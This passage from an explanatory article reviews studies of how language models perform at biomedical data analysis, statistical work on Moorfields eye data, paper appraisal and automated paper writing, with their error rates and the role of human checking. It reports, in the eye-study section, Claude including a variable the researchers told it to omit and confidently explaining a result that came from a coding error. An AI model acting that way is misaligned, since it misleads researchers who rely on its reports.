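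According to Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find*, a graduate student and a high school student did this work with the language models. Marina Sirota, a co-author of the study, told Live Science that the data were already "in good shape", in tables the AI could easily read. Preparing data is often a large part of an analysis, so starting with messy hospital records would be a harder test.

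These programs predicted biological outcomes, as the UVA simulations did, and the best of them did it about as well as a typical team of specialists. But the 2,000 samples contained the information about how a placenta ages, so the language models only had to choose a suitable method for extracting it. In the UVA study, the language models had no measurements, so everything in a network had to come from what they had learned in training.

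The models' ages also suggest that the task made the difference. The UVA researchers used GPT-5.2 Pro, which is newer than 4o and o3-mini-high. If general ability mattered most, GPT-5.2 Pro should have done better.

### Code that runs but gives the wrong answer

Most of the failures Sarwal and colleagues describe were easy to notice. For instance, a program stopped when it tried to load a package that doesn't exist. An analysis that runs to the end but contains a mistake is more dangerous because the mistake is harder to notice.

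Wu, Fu and colleagues looked for such mistakes in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (September 2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data behind a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for wet macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. In some runs, Claude only had to propose research questions. In others, it received the study's aims, then wrote and carried out its own statistical plan. In the rest, it carried out a detailed plan that the researchers had written. They tried each task three times in each of three versions of the product (Chat, Code and Cowork), making 27 runs in all.

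All nine of Claude's plans used the right kind of statistics, and 17 of the 18 analyses produced results. Its estimates of how long a typical eye took to reach good vision were almost identical to one another.

When Claude worked from its own plan in Chat or Code, all six runs left out the same 184 of 5,978 eyes because the code wrongly excluded values equal to a cutoff. The mistake triggered no error message, so a user could easily have missed it. Repeating the run didn't help, because Claude made the same mistake each time. The UVA researchers' confidence measure has the same weakness, since ten runs can agree on a wrong reaction.

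The researchers' detailed plan largely fixed the problem of missing eyes but led to another error. In the plan, they told Claude to leave the number of injections out of a formula and explained why, but Claude generally included it anyway. In the published study, eyes that started with vision five letters better on an eye chart reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. Four of the eight completed runs estimated the increase at only 22% to 26%.

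In one run, the code reversed an effect, so better initial vision seemed to shorten the time that good vision lasted. Claude called this paradoxical and explained it confidently. An eye specialist would probably have suspected an error in the code. Of the 17 written summaries, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor problems and two had clinically important errors.

Good plans did not always lead to good code. Two of Claude's best plans led to two of the worst analyses. One program crashed, and the other included a variable that the plan had excluded. The least specific plan led to code that selected exactly the right eyes. Nine plans are too few to prove that planning is useless, but a researcher can't approve a plan and assume that the analysis will be correct.

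In both this study and the UVA study, the language models produced work that looked competent in outline but had errors that only became clear when somebody compared it with a reference. Such references can also be flawed. Wu and colleagues checked the published analysis and found that several variables violated an assumption of its statistical model, and that it hadn't accounted for some eyes belonging to the same patient. Claude's original runs had the same faults, but when the researchers explicitly asked for diagnostic checks, Claude ran them in 17 of 18 cases.

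The researchers also tested whether Claude was repeating the published results. Without the data, it could recall that the study had 5,978 eyes and that the ratio for starting vision was 1.43. But when its code calculated different numbers, it reported those, so it wasn't copying the answers. A similar check would be harder in the UVA study, where the language models had nothing to calculate and could only recall.

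### Reading and judging papers

Reading papers and deciding what they show is the task closest to building a network by hand. Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, tested language models on this task using 24 papers about whether a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer in people. The evidence is mixed, so a model couldn't simply repeat an accepted answer.

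GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each filled in a long questionnaire about every paper. Three experts, from a pool of seven, answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge. There was often no single right answer, so the researchers measured how well the experts agreed with one another, then added a language model to the group as another expert. If the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another, the average agreement would fall.

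Adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano did not significantly change overall agreement, while adding either Gemini model lowered it. This is good evidence that the GPT models' answers were close to the experts', but the researchers' word "indistinguishable" is a little strong, because a modest difference could easily go unnoticed with only 24 papers.

The Gemini models scored papers too highly. One paper compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, which can suggest a link but can't show that a virus causes the disease. The two models gave it 8 and 10 out of 10 on the researchers' criteria for deciding whether a microbe causes cancer, and even counted it as evidence about prevention.

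In the UVA study, by contrast, Gemini was the cautious model. It gave fewer reactions, but a larger share of them were correct. The UVA researchers used a newer version, which may explain the difference. It may also be that a model's caution in one task does little to predict its caution in another.

In 75 longer answers per model, the researchers found no fabrications or misreadings by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, two by Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven by GPT-5 Nano. All nine were in answers about a study's methods or limitations. The models also tended to overlook sample size and were less likely than the experts to mention possible errors in a paper.

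They did worst at finding contradictions within a paper. A human reader had found 13. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 found any of these, and only one of the 13. When the researchers supplied just the passages, tables or figures that contained the contradictions, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano nine. (Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results because of technical limits.)

Kokkas and colleagues conclude that the language models can recognize contradictions but struggle with the length of a full paper. That is plausible, but giving the models selected passages also showed them where to look, and finding the right passage is most of the task. A fairer test would include passages of the same length without contradictions, to see how often the models report one that isn't there. The models sometimes did this with full papers. GPT-5 reported two false contradictions, though it also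 found five real ones that the human reader had missed.

These results are fairly encouraging for network building. The language models did much better when given a paper than the UVA results might suggest, and they can read one in minutes, while the experts typically needed more than two hours to complete the questionnaire. A language model might therefore draft a better network from the papers that the curators used than from memory. But a curator also has to decide whether an experiment shows that one protein acts on another, and the models were weakest at judging methods.

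### How much does human help improve the results?

An early experiment had encouraging results. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called data-to-paper, which led ChatGPT through 17 steps from a dataset to a finished paper in about an hour. When the researchers let the system choose its own questions about two public datasets, eight of the ten papers were sound apart from minor wording problems, and the other two had fundamental errors. The papers weren't very original. One of the datasets concerned Twitter use in the US Congress, so the experiment only partly tested biomedical research.

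The researchers then asked the system to reproduce two published medical studies. One was a simple study of a policy change in a newborn intensive care unit. All ten analyses of it were correct, and eight papers reported the findings properly. The other study compared several models for predicting how deep to place a breathing tube in a child. When the researchers gave the system the full research goal, 90% of the papers had errors. The error rate fell to between 10% and 20% when they asked it to compare fewer models.

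A language model can be good at every step of a long analysis and still often fail at the analysis as a whole, just as it can with a long path in a signaling network.

People can keep these errors from compounding by correcting a step before the next one depends on it. In data-to-paper, two or three one-sentence comments per run, usually on the code, were enough to produce accurate papers even for the harder goal. But Ifargan and colleagues provide only three such papers, and the people making the comments knew the system well and also knew the published answer, which someone analyzing new data wouldn't have.

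Zifeng Wang and co-workers ran a larger test, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, using 293 coding tasks from 39 published biomedical studies. Live Science reports that the language models' accuracy was below 40% when they planned their own work and 74% when they first wrote a step-by-step plan and a researcher reviewed it. Some of that gain may come from writing the plan separately rather than from the researcher's review. The remaining 26% error rate is consistent with the eye study, where errors appeared after the plan was settled.

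These results support Saucerman's view that language models need human help. They also show that the person helping has to know enough to recognize a mistake and has to check the work itself, including the code. Wu and colleagues warn that this checking uses up much of the time the AI saves, and that beginners, who would benefit most from an automatic analyst, are the least able to check its work.

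### Why some tasks go better than others

The studies used different models and scoring systems, so it would be wrong to rank the tasks by their percentages. It is more useful to compare the tasks by where the information came from and how a user could discover a mistake.

| Study | Task | Main source of information | How a user could find a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewari and colleagues | Draft a network | Memory | Check each reaction against papers, or test the simulation against experiments |
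| Sarwal and colleagues | Write a prediction program | Patient data | Run the program and test its predictions on new data |
| Wu and colleagues | Carry out a statistical analysis | Patient data | Read the code |
| Kokkas and colleagues | Appraise a paper | The paper | Read the paper |

The UVA task is the only one of the four in which the language models had to supply the facts themselves, which is probably the main reason the result doesn't apply to data analysis. A language model can't recall a reaction it never learned, but a program can find a pattern in data from 2,000 placentas even if no one has written about it.

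The UVA test was also unusual because so many answers had to be right together. One missing reaction can break a whole path in a network, whereas an appraisal of a paper can still be useful if the language model misses one limitation. Statistical analysis falls in between, since an error in one formula may leave the other results intact.

How well the models appear to perform also depends on the human work they are compared with. Sarwal and colleagues compared the language models with teams doing the same task, and Kokkas and colleagues compared them with experts reading the same papers. Tewari and colleagues compared answers given from memory with networks that people had built from many papers. That is the right standard for deciding whether a draft is ready to use, but it makes the models look worse than a comparison with an unaided biologist would. Ian McCulloh, a computer scientist at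 Johns Hopkins University, told Live Science about a client who complained that an AI missed 15% of cases, without realizing that his employees missed 25%. Nobody has reported how many of the 191 hypertrophy reactions a heart biologist could list from memory when given the same genes.
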